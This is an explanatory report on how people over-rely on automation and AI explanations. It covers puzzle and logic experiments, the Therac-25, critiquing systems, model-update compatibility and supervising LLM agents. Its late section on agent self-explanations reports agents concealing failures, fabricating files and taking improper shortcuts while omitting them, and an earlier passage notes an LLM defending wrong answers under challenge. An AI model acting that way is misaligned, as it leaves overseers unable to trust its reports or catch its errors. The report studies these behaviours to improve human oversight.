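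| Information shown with the AI's answer | Visual: followed correct answers | Visual: recovered from wrong answers | Logic: followed correct answers | Logic: recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, when the AI was wrong, people who saw probabilities recovered the correct answer more than twice as often as people who read an explanation. This is weak evidence that fluent explanations hide errors, because the difference across conditions is not statistically significant in the latest version of the paper (p = 0.055), and each recovery rate comes from only 20 people and 80 answers. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Failure to recover is also not always over-reliance,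 because a person can reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one, and people working without AI solved only about a quarter of these puzzles.

The order reversed on the logic questions. Recovery there was also higher with LLM explanations than with explanations written by experts (36.2 per cent) or no explanation (27.5 per cent). The paper reports a significant difference in recovery, but it prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. Accuracy was clearly higher with LLM explanations (72.5 per cent) than in the other groups (47 to 55.5 per cent).

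Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the reversal. Readers can compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, but for a visual puzzle they must translate the words back into shapes. The AI also often spread its probabilities over several answers on the visual puzzles, which is a useful sign of doubt, while on the logic questions it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. But the tasks, AI models, explanations and probabilities all changed together, so the experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

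Even the useful probabilities were hard for people to use well. On the visual puzzles, the group that saw them answered 60.5 per cent correctly. The researchers later calculated from the same group's answers that the score would have been 69.5 per cent if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The higher score is therefore a benchmark, not the result of a tested design.

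### How a persuasive explanation does harm

A convincing explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers are less likely to come with one. Suppose an AI gives convincing explanations for 95 per cent of its correct answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. An operator who puts the chance of error at 40 per cent should lower it only to about 39 per cent after reading one. But if the operator assumes that only 15 per cent of wrong answers come with one, the estimate falls to just under 10 per cent, and checking no longer seems worthwhile.

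An explanation can be persuasive without being accurate. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, found that deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones in an online experiment with 589 people. The deceptive explanations were misleading on purpose, so the experiment does not show how persuasive a faulty system's accidental errors would be.

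Asking the system to defend its answer is not an independent check either. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees challenged an LLM's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged it, the more strongly its replies defended the original answer, even when it was wrong.

Explanations can also improve decisions on average while making people worse at catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that combined several kinds of data, called modalities, and was right in 75 per cent of cases. People who saw only its overall advice followed 67.8 per cent of correct advice and overrode 43.8 per cent of wrong advice. People who also saw explanations and separate advice from each modality followed 77.4 per cent of correct advice but overrode only 35.4 per cent of wrong advice. The share of appropriate decisions (following correct advice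 or overriding wrong advice) rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent.

That gain depends on the AI's reliability. If people kept the same habits, the fuller display would do worse than the simple one once reliability fell below about 47 per cent. At 30 per cent, it would lead to appropriate decisions in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the simple display.

### Making people think first

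Cognitive forcing procedures, such as requiring operators to give their own answer before they see the automation's, prompt operators to check even when they wouldn't have chosen to. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues reported that such procedures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though people liked them less.

Later results are less encouraging. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, classifying the sound first did not protect physicians from a failing system. Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows why answering first may not be enough. In it, 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer at each step.

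| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can notice a disagreement, but they still have to work out who is wrong. These students were usually wrong, so they had good reason to defer. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82 per cent of the time if their initial confidence had been lowest and 36 per cent of the time if it had been highest. Deferring less when confident helps only if confident people are more often right. The explanation then raised confidence without improving accuracy, even though everyone had already committed to an answer. No group saw the AI's answer from the start, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether answering first was better.

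Gegoff and colleagues also forced everyone to judge whether the program's information was accurate, but people still accepted about a third of the wrong plans from the more reliable program. Requiring a judgement evidently did not ensure that they examined the evidence closely.

### What predicts the direction of the effect

An explanation seems most likely to reduce over-reliance when it makes a specific claim that the operator can quickly check against evidence from outside the system. RoboLeader's reasons met this condition, as did the arguments about logic questions, which people could compare with the question itself. The missing storm symbols also met it, but they did not lead people to reject wrong plans more often. Operators therefore need a reason to check even when checking is easy, and years of reliable performance by the system remove that reason.

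The effect of an explanation on over-reliance also depends on whether it looks different when the system is wrong. A spread of probabilities can reveal doubt, but a confidence figure can't if it is the same for right and wrong answers. Operators must also know how to use the difference, and RoboLeader's operators did not know how to use the age of its reports. Adding information does not reliably help, since adding a reason helped but adding the report's age did harm.

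Trust ratings don't predict whether explanations will reduce over-reliance or increase it. In Wright's first experiment, the group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions also trusted RoboLeader least. On Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, the group that recovered from the most errors gave the AI the highest average trust rating, although the differences in trust were not significant.

Correcting the operator's belief about the error rate can also reduce over-reliance, and feedback may do this better than an explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to how helpful an assistant was when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, the assistant's helpfulness had no detectable effect on their reliance by the final trials. But feedback is not always enough. In Holland and Neyedli's colour task,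 trust barely changed even when people saw the correct answer every time.

None of the experiments with vehicles, ships or convoys changed the system's reliability partway through, and participants had time to learn how often it was wrong. After a fault, an operator decides whether to check the system using an error rate learned before the fault. These experiments don't show which kinds of explanation would prompt a check in time.

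## How can explanations help operators catch their own errors?

Operators can make mistakes even when the automation is working perfectly. They press the wrong key, misjudge a situation or forget a step. Information from the system can help them notice these errors, but which information helps depends on the kind of error.

### Slips, mistakes and mode errors

*Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) adopts human-factors researcher Erik Hollnagel's distinction between mistakes, where the plan is wrong, and slips, where the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly. An operator who means to send a rover to drum 12 but clicks on drum 21 has made a slip, while one who sends it to drum 21 after misreading the inspection schedule has made a mistake.

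A mode error means acting as if the system were in another state, such as pressing the accelerator to go forward when the car is in reverse. Faults can turn good habits into mode errors. If the flying pilot of flight 447 believed that the aircraft could not stall, then holding the stick back was a mode error, because the aircraft was in alternate law and no longer had the stall protection of normal law.

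The psychologist Abigail Sellen used a diary study of about 600 everyday errors to examine how people discover their own errors. Bremers and colleagues reproduce her figures for the 527 cases she could classify. The examples below are illustrations.

| How the error came to light | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| From the action itself | Seeing one's hand reach for the wrong switch | 11.2% |
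| From its outcome | The wrong lamp comes on | 39.5% |
| Something blocked the next step | The key does not fit the lock | 7.6% |
| Someone else noticed | A colleague points it out | 15.6% |
| Remembering a forgotten step, or being unable to go on without it | Finding the kettle cold | 26.2% |

Excluding forgotten steps, people discovered just over half of their slips and mistakes from the outcome. That is tolerable at home, where the outcome is usually quick and harmless, but in a control room the outcome may take hours to appear or may itself be an accident. The diaries also can't include errors that nobody noticed, so people must miss more errors than the table shows.

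An interface can support each of these routes. A message that repeats the command ("Going to drum 21") lets an operator catch a slip before it has consequences. It doesn't help an operator who misread the schedule, because that operator meant to send the rover to drum 21. A forecast of the result might help in that case by showing the expected outcome while the operator can still correct the mistake. To catch a mode error, the operator needs to see the current mode next to the command.

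Sellen also distinguishes between detecting an error, identifying what went wrong, and recovering. An interlock that blocks a command without giving a reason helps only with detection.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between mid-1985 and early 1987. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, analyse a sequence of events common to two of the accidents.

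The operator typed in the treatment data and then went back to change one or more values, but she finished too quickly for the software to register the change. The screen showed the new values and indicated that the machine was ready, so she started the treatment. The machine delivered a dose based on the old values.

To work out what the operator could have known, Moses and Shamo use epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. They call all the information available to her at a given moment her local state. Here it consists of the status of the data entry and the status of the machine, both as the screen shows them. She knows a fact p only if her local state rules out every situation in which p is false:

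The operator knows p in situation s if and only if p is true in every situation that gives her the same local state as s.

The table compares a safe treatment with an overdose after an edit.

| | Machine has processed the edit | Machine has not processed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry, on the screen | Modified and complete | Modified and complete |
| Machine status, on the screen | Treating | Treating |
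| Values the machine uses | New | Old |

The columns differ only in the last row. The operator could not see that row, so she could not know when the machine was using the new values, though it used them many times.

Moses and Shamo prove a stronger result. They call an operator's knowledge sound if everything she concludes is true, and adequate if she can always recognise an unacceptable state. With this display, no set of rules could have made her knowledge both sound and adequate. A rule such as "after an edit, the treatment is wrong" would be false in the left-hand column, but without such a rule she would miss the overdose in the right-hand column. More training could at most have taught her to suspect every edit.

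Moses and Shamo propose that editing a value should disable treatment and turn the "ready" indicator red until the machine has processed the new data. The two situations would then look different on the display, and Moses and Shamo prove that the operator's knowledge would be satisfactory.

The proof assumes that the indicator is correct, but the original software did not register the edit, so an indicator controlled by the same part of the software might have stayed green. It would be safer for any keystroke in the data fields to cancel "ready" directly, or for the screen to show the settings read back from the machine beside the values the operator typed. The analysis also assumes that the machine has no other faults and that the operator reads the display correctly.

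Moses and Shamo warn against adding an indicator for every fact an operator might need. Their method lets designers look for pairs of situations that look identical to the operator but call for different actions, and add only the information that distinguishes them.

### Systems that object

Better status information would have let the Therac operator see the problem. It would not help someone who has chosen the wrong treatment, because the screen would correctly show what the machine was doing. That person needs an independent judgement of the decision.

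A critiquing system, or critic, can help operators catch their own errors. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critics as programs that take a problem and the user's partial or final solution and return a critique of the solution. The person decides first, and the critic flags a problem only if it finds one. This suits fields where nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge, or where people are unwilling to give up the decision. A critic has to recognise some bad answers, which is often easier than producing a good one.

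The rules can be simple. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes critics for doctors' prescriptions that use rules of the form "if conditions then criticism". For example, if the patient is allergic to penicillin and the drug is amoxicillin, the program might object and name the allergy. According to the paper, critics have had more effect on medical practice than systems that doctors consult on demand. That makes sense for catching errors, because people who don't suspect an error have no reason to ask for help.

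The best-known experiments come from blood banks, where medical technologists have to identify antibodies in a patient's blood that might attack donated cells before a transfusion. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used a computer critic with technologists who had no computer support. Over four test cases, the group with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). Chance is an implausible explanation for the difference, but the p-value does not measure how many errors the critic prevented.

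In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, a study from the 1990s that went online in 2020, Guerlain and colleagues compared two computer designs in a pilot with 32 certified technologists. In one design, the computer acted as a critic, watching the technologist do the analysis and criticising it. In the other, it completed subtasks whenever the technologist asked. The design that completed subtasks led to 29 per cent more errors than the critic.

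The "brittleness" in the title is the tendency of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules, to fail on cases their designers did not anticipate. A critic plausibly has an advantage in such cases because technologists who have done the analysis themselves have grounds for doubting a bad objection, while those who receive a finished subtask may simply build on it. A critic whose rules don't cover a case may also do little harm, since the technologist's answer stands unless they change it in response to an objection. Neither overall result shows how far this advantage extends, because a critic could prevent many errors on familiar cases and still mislead people on unfamiliar ones.

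Critics can also change people's work without objecting. *The Cognitive Ergonomics of Knowledge-Based Design Support Systems* reports on four professional designers of telephone interfaces who worked with a critic. The critic often influenced them indirectly, because they anticipated what it would do. Counting accepted objections would therefore underestimate a critic's effect.

### Explaining a likely misconception

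A person who has chosen B and learns only why the program recommends A may still not see what is wrong with B. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing A rather than B. If the explanation comes after the person has answered, the answer shows what B is. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to predict B instead, so that the explanation could come before the decision.

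Their participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these was Natalie, a 62-year-old who is not very active and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The program suggested pilates and added that many people would choose resistance training. It had learned to predict the popular choice from earlier answers by laypeople, and its idea of the best choice came from a specialist in exercise science. To find what to explain, it compared the two exercises on each feature, such as intensity or flexibility:

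difference on a feature = weight of the feature × (fit of the suggested exercise − fit of the popular one)

The explanation omits features with a difference of zero. For Natalie, pilates was better for flexibility and resistance training was better for muscle, so the explanation discussed only flexibility and muscle. A language model then turned the result into sentences.

The analysis included 628 people in five groups. Each person answered five questions alone, then fourteen with the support assigned to their group, then five more alone. The researchers set the AI to be right on ten of those fourteen questions. The table shows averages adjusted for how well people did at the start.

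| Support on the fourteen questions | Correct afterwards, working alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, after they had made it | 43% | 59% |

People learned more when explanations contrasted the AI's choice with the choice they were predicted to make than when explanations gave only reasons for the AI's choice (p = 0.02). The gain of eight percentage points is less than half a question on a five-question test, but it came from only fourteen practice questions. The advantage over a random contrast was smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so it is less clear that predicting the person's misconception helped. The researchers removed people with very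 low scores from the groups with AI but not from those without it. This could exaggerate the benefit of having AI, though it should matter less for comparisons between types of explanation.

Explanations that responded to the person's actual choice did not produce significantly more learning than the others. They also made people feel less competent and less free than explanations that gave a contrast before the decision. Perceived competence did not correlate with learning, so operators' impressions would be a poor guide to which explanation teaches them most.

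Better judgement is valuable to operators because they still have it when the system is wrong or switched off. But Buçinca and colleagues tested crowdworkers on one task and measured their learning only minutes after practice. None of the explanations reduced over-reliance.

After a fault, the operator's most likely error is often to choose the option that was correct before it, so designers may be able to predict the error without training a model on human choices. For example, a message could state that most operators would send the rover down the aisle, but that this route now needs a gripper that has failed. Model reconciliation, which corrects the operator's presumed beliefs, would produce a similar message from the rover's plan.

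A system can also infer a misunderstanding from what the person does. In 2019, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes proposed a way to do this, called reward coaching. The robot starts with the task's rewards, the benefits and penalties attached to different results. It predicts what people would do if they did not know about some of these, and looks for the missing knowledge that best explains the person's behaviour. If not knowing this could lead to a serious failure, the robot tells the person what they seem to have missed.

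Suppose an operator is choosing the rover's routes, and drum 7 has started to leak. An operator who knows about the leak picks a route past drum 7 in 5 per cent of cases, and one who doesn't know picks one in 60 per cent. The software starts with a 20 per cent probability that the operator doesn't know, or odds of 1 to 4. If the operator picks a route past drum 7, the odds are multiplied by 12, to 3 to 1. A second such choice raises them to 36 to 1 if the two choices are independent. Waiting for the second choice gives stronger evidence but exposes the rover to the leak again.

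The inference depends on which possible misunderstandings the robot considers. If the operator clicked on the wrong route by accident, explaining the leak is pointless, and repeating the command back would have been enough. If the operator knows that a colleague sealed the drum an hour ago, the robot's information is out of date. A question such as "This route passes drum 7, which is leaking. Continue?" allows for both possibilities.

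### "I made an error" or "the system has changed"

After a bad result, an operator has to decide whether their own action or a change in the system caused it. Suppose the operator of a treatment plant wants to add a chemical to a tank at 40 litres a minute, but the flow meter shows 60. The difference could have at least four causes.

| Operator typed | Controller is using | Valve delivers | Diagnosis | Response |
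|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 litres a minute | 60 | Slip | Enter 40 |
| 40 | 40% of the maximum of 150 | 60 | Mode error | Change the units, then enter 40 |
| 40 | 60 litres a minute, the previous setting | 60 | The software did not process the entry | Stop the flow, then report the software fault |
| 40 | 40 litres a minute | 60 | The valve has failed | Close the valve by hand |

A wrong diagnosis causes problems whether the fault is the valve's or the operator's. If the valve has failed but the operator suspects a typing error, entering 40 again will change nothing and the tank may overflow. If the operator is working in the wrong units but blames the valve, a technician will take apart a working valve while the operator repeats the error on the backup line.

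The flow meter shows 60 in all of these cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The first two columns can distinguish them if the system records what the operator typed separately from what the controller is using. The third row is the Therac-25 problem, which a screen showing only the typed value would hide. If everything matches and the result is still bad, the operator should consider a mistake, such as 40 litres being the wrong amount for this tank.

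A log can outweigh a strong initial suspicion that the operator made a typing error. Suppose this operator mistypes one entry in 200 and the valve sticks on one in 2,000. If these are the only two possibilities, a typing error is ten times as likely as a stuck valve. But if the log shows 40, and it records a wrong value only once in 1,000 entries, the odds of a typing error fall to at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to 1. A stuck valve is then at least 100 times as likely as a typing error.

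Without a log, the operator could try a small, harmless command, such as 20. A flow of 20 would suggest an earlier slip, a flow of 30 the wrong units, and a flow of 60 a stuck valve. This test can mislead when a fault is intermittent. If a Therac operator had entered the same correction again more slowly, it would have worked, and she might have concluded that she had mistyped it before.

People seem to misjudge whether an error is theirs or the system's. The pilot flying flight 447 said he had no control of the aircraft, although it was responding to his inputs. The physicians using the failing heart-sound classifier doubted themselves before they doubted the system. An explanation that only justifies the system's output could worsen this self-doubt, because it presents every disagreement as the operator's error.

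Sometimes an operator makes an error because the system has changed, for example by using yesterday's procedure on a system that failed overnight. Correcting the action without reporting the change means the next operator may make the same error.

### False objections and faulty critics

Many of a critic's objections to an operator's decisions will themselves be wrong. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A critic objects to 90 per cent of the wrong decisions and 10 per cent of the right ones. That gives 45 justified objections and 95 false ones, so about two in three objections are wrong even though the critic judges 90 per cent of the decisions correctly. For a better operator, who gets only 20 decisions wrong, about five in six objections would be wrong.

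The reasons given with an objection let the operator tell justified objections from false ones. An operator who accepted every objection would correct 45 errors and introduce 95. One who accepted 80 per cent of the justified objections and 20 per cent of the false ones would correct 36 and introduce 19. The table shows what happens if this second operator keeps accepting objections at the same rates after a fault makes the critic object to 30 per cent of all decisions, right or wrong. It assumes that every justified objection the operator accepts leads to the right decision.

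| Per 1,000 decisions | Working critic | Faulty critic |
|---|---|---|
| Justified objections | 45 | 15 |
| False objections | 95 | 285 |
| Right decisions without the critic | 950 | 950 |
| Right decisions after the operator responds | 967 | 905 |

The faulty critic leaves this operator worse off than having no critic. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggests that this harm is realistic. On questions the AI got wrong, people with AI support answered 14 per cent correctly, compared with 29 per cent for people without it. People who chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion followed wrong suggestions as often as the others did. Buçinca and colleagues think that an explanation aimed at a person's own choice may be especially persuasive, which would weaken the protection that cognitive forcing is supposed to give.

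Some of those matches were probably the participants' own errors. To make the AI's wrong suggestions plausible, the researchers used the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose. When someone in the answer-first group had already picked that exercise, the program gave reasons supporting the choice. A real critic trained on records of human decisions could similarly share people's most common errors, and would then confirm those errors instead of catching them.

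The faulty critic in the table raises 300 objections per 1,000 decisions, up from 140. An operator who notices the increase faces the attribution problem again, because a decline in the operator's own work would also produce more objections. The operator can tell the two causes apart by testing the critic on stored cases with known answers. If the critic now objects to correct decisions that it used to accept, the critic has changed.

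It is harder to notice when a critic stops objecting, because operators can mistake the lack of objections for approval. Moses and Shamo make the same point about a brake fluid warning light. While the light is off, the driver cannot tell whether the car has enough fluid or the light is broken. Submitting a known error to the critic at the start of each shift would show whether it still objects, provided the test uses the same data and software as a real decision.

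## Do the findings hold for people who supervise AI agents?

"AI agent" now means software built around a large language model that plans a task and carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a file editor or a web search. The person supervising it acts as an operator, who assigns the task, may approve some steps and checks the result. Most of the evidence on how well people do this job comes from cockpits, control rooms and programs that give advice. Agents differ from these in ways that could make a change in capability harder to notice.

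### What differs from a control room

Engineers can list many of the ways a valve or a Pitot probe fails, and operators can learn a procedure for each. Nobody has such a list for an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers cannot list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance, because they build agents to choose their own steps. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs much more than testing single answers.

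An agent's failures can also look like success. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes failure as an ordinary part of how agents work. Agents misread what the user wants, lose context, fail when using tools or finish only part of a job. A pilot can see at once that an airspeed of 60 knots in cruise is wrong, but a supervisor may not notice that an agent's report omits half the evidence, because it may read as well as a complete one. Agents also produce plans, reasoning, tool requests and files faster than a person can review them.

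An agent's capabilities can change without any part breaking. The table gives hypothetical examples.

| Cause | What happens | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The provider replaces the language model, and the new one handles refunds wrongly | The same screen and the same confident style |
| Lost tool | The web search stops working, and the agent answers from what the model learned in training | A fluent answer that may be out of date |
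| Missing context | The software shortens a long conversation, and an early instruction drops out | Work that ignores the instruction |

Operators could be told about the last two automatically. The software that runs the agent can register that a search returned an error or that it has cut some text, and ordinary program code could report this without relying on the language model to mention it. Updates are harder to explain, because the provider knows when the model changed but may not know how the change affects a particular operator's tasks.

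### The "Looks Fine to Me" experiment

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether people catch an agent's silent errors. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. The interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the system had done well before, roughly in line with the cost-benefit account of checking. Some skipped checks on purpose. Others realised only afterwards that they had skipped them, including one who discovered that an AI had cited a nonexistent article. Interviewees also described staying busy without evaluating anything, for example by repeatedly telling the agent to fix something until it worked.

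In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Every function had to pass hidden automated tests, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the tests did not catch in two, and failed the tests in two, where a comment explained the problem.

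One task was to add up a member's approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent defect left refunds out of the total. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

The researchers logged everything participants did on the computer, tracked their gaze with smart glasses, and recorded heart and breathing data with a watch. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work and how confident they were that the result met every requirement.

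People readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The table shows their progress.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
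| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from people who had not run a targeted check. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, the person never produced evidence that could have revealed it. In five more, the evidence was on the screen but the person didn't understand it. Ordinary inattention explains little of this, since people nearly always checked something.

Programming skill seemed to help people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

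### Confidence and detection

People's confidence was almost useless as a sign of whether they had missed a defect. In 79 per cent of the tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Average confidence in the first round of three tasks was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, compared with 4.22 and 3.94 in the second round. The share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across the six functions, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5.

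People can't report what they have missed, which is also a problem with self-rated situation awareness. An employer therefore can't use operators' confidence to decide which of their work to recheck.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared each participant's ratings across tasks. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they fixed. People also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time must have been spent fixing it. They spent a smaller share of their time typing on these tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze, heart and breathing measures did not reliably indicate whether a participant had fixed the defect.

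Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They did extra checks about as often as before, but they found and recognised the defect more often. Their average confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the feedback, and the experiment can't separate the two.

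A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. They found no overall difference between silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and those that came after it, but that comparison is weak because everyone had already encountered a visible failure by the second round.

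Real operators might do worse than the participants, because four of each person's six tasks began with defective code, which gave participants far more reason to check than someone whose agent is usually right. But the tasks were short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered. The experiment also did not compare explanations. Its visible failures combined an alarm (the failed tests) with an explanation (the comment), so it cannot show how much each contributed.

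### When an update breaks familiar cases

The defects in that experiment were single wrong outputs. A model update can change which outputs are wrong, and an operator who has learned where the old model fails may then check the wrong things. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of this, the compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

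If the old model is right on 90 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 94, including only 84 of the original 90, compatibility is 84 ÷ 90, or 93 per cent. The new model has fixed all ten old errors but made six new ones on cases the old model got right.

An operator who knew the old model well might have done its ten hard cases by hand and accepted the other 90. If the manual work was perfect, all 100 cases came out right. The updated model gets six different cases wrong. An operator who keeps the same habits will redo ten cases that the model now gets right and accept the six it gets wrong, so the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 94% even though the model's has risen from 90% to 94%.

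Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective. Players could accept an AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also work out the answer themselves, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, so always accepting its answer earned an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents. To make money, players had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

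Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85 per cent. Players did better if the remaining errors were all on objects they already knew the AI got wrong, such as small blue squares. If the update introduced errors on other objects, they scored lower than players whose AI had never improved, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. Players saw the result of every decision, but many people who supervise agents don't, so relearning would take them longer.

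Ordinary training does not protect familiar cases. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every program improved, but compatibility was only between 40 and 76 per cent. An update from such a small first data set is probably more disruptive than most. Their remedy adds a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

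total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

When λ is 2, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts three times as much as the same mistake on a case it got wrong. In tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

An operator who uses another company's agent can't retrain it but can run a stored set of tasks on the old and new versions. A list of the six tasks that now fail would be far more useful than knowing that accuracy had risen from 90 to 94 per cent. But an agent can give different results when it repeats a task. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on every task, a second run of the same model will succeed on only about 90 per cent of the tasks that the first run completed, which gives a "compatibility" of about 90 per cent without any update.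 The operator therefore needs to run the old version twice and check whether the new version differs from it by more than those two runs differ from each other.

### Do people notice an update?

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) reports a later experiment in which 252 people searched for matches to American Civil War portraits. For each of eight searches, the website used one of two face-recognition models, and participants weren't told which. The older model returned an average of 378 candidates and the newer one 20. After every search but the first, participants saw how many results that search and the previous one had returned, and judged whether the model had changed.

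Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.9 per cent of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57 per cent of the comparisons where there was one and in 62 per cent of those where there wasn't. This gives a d′ of about −0.1, which means they had no useful ability to tell the two apart. Their tendency to answer "different" explains why, as Mohanty and colleagues note, they did better when the model had changed (57 per cent right) than when it had not (38 per cent).

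Participants did rate the newer model as more accurate, so they noticed the difference in quality without tracing it to the model. Most searches also used a new photograph, and people may have attributed the number of results to the photograph. An agent's operator has the same difficulty, because tasks differ from day to day and a bad result could come from a hard task rather than a change in the agent.

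Even people who know about an update may not understand it. In a two-week diary study, Mohanty and colleagues let ten regular users of a photo-identification site switch openly between the two models, and the users formed different theories about how the models behaved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports in its literature summary that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that telling people a model has changed can help repair trust after failures. But a bare notice of a change, like "PROT LOST", leaves the operator to work out which tasks the change affects.

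### Explanations that the agent writes itself

The rover's message about a broken gripper comes from sensors, whereas an agent's explanation of its work usually comes from the same language model that did the work. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it identifies what actually caused the output.

Current models' explanations do not reliably reflect how the models reach their answers. The review *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's written chain of reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results or fabricating files.

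A researcher can test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to one answer. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation would mention the hint. The test can reveal an omission but can't prove that an explanation is complete, because the answer may also depend on things the researcher didn't vary.

Because an agent's explanations can omit problems, it makes sense for an operator to act on the problems they mention but to take little comfort when they mention none. Suppose an agent takes an improper shortcut in 30 of 100 tasks and admits it in 10 of those 30. The other 90 explanations mention no shortcut, but 20 of those tasks involved one, so a clean explanation should lower the operator's estimate of the chance of a shortcut only from 30 to 22 per cent. An admission is strong evidence of a shortcut, as long as the agent rarely admits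 to shortcuts it didn't take.

Explanations can still be useful as lists of claims to check. If an agent reports in its summary that it read three files and that all the tests passed, a supervisor can check the log kept by the software that runs the agent to see whether it opened the files and ran the tests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing summaries with logs. The log doesn't record why the agent acted, but a record of what it did is usually enough to catch a lost tool or a skipped step.

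Asking the agent to check its own work is a weaker safeguard. Some participants in the coding experiment did this, and one had the agent write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise the agent's reply may make the person more confident without making them more accurate, as the explanations did for students in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

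Article 14 of the EU AI Act, like much other guidance, assumes that the overseer can notice anomalies. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", arguing that the way companies design and deploy agents wears down this ability.

Agents often ask for permission to continue, and people who keep approving harmless requests stop reading them. If an agent made 120 requests a day and each needed two minutes of thought, proper review would take four hours, which would defeat much of the purpose of having the agent.

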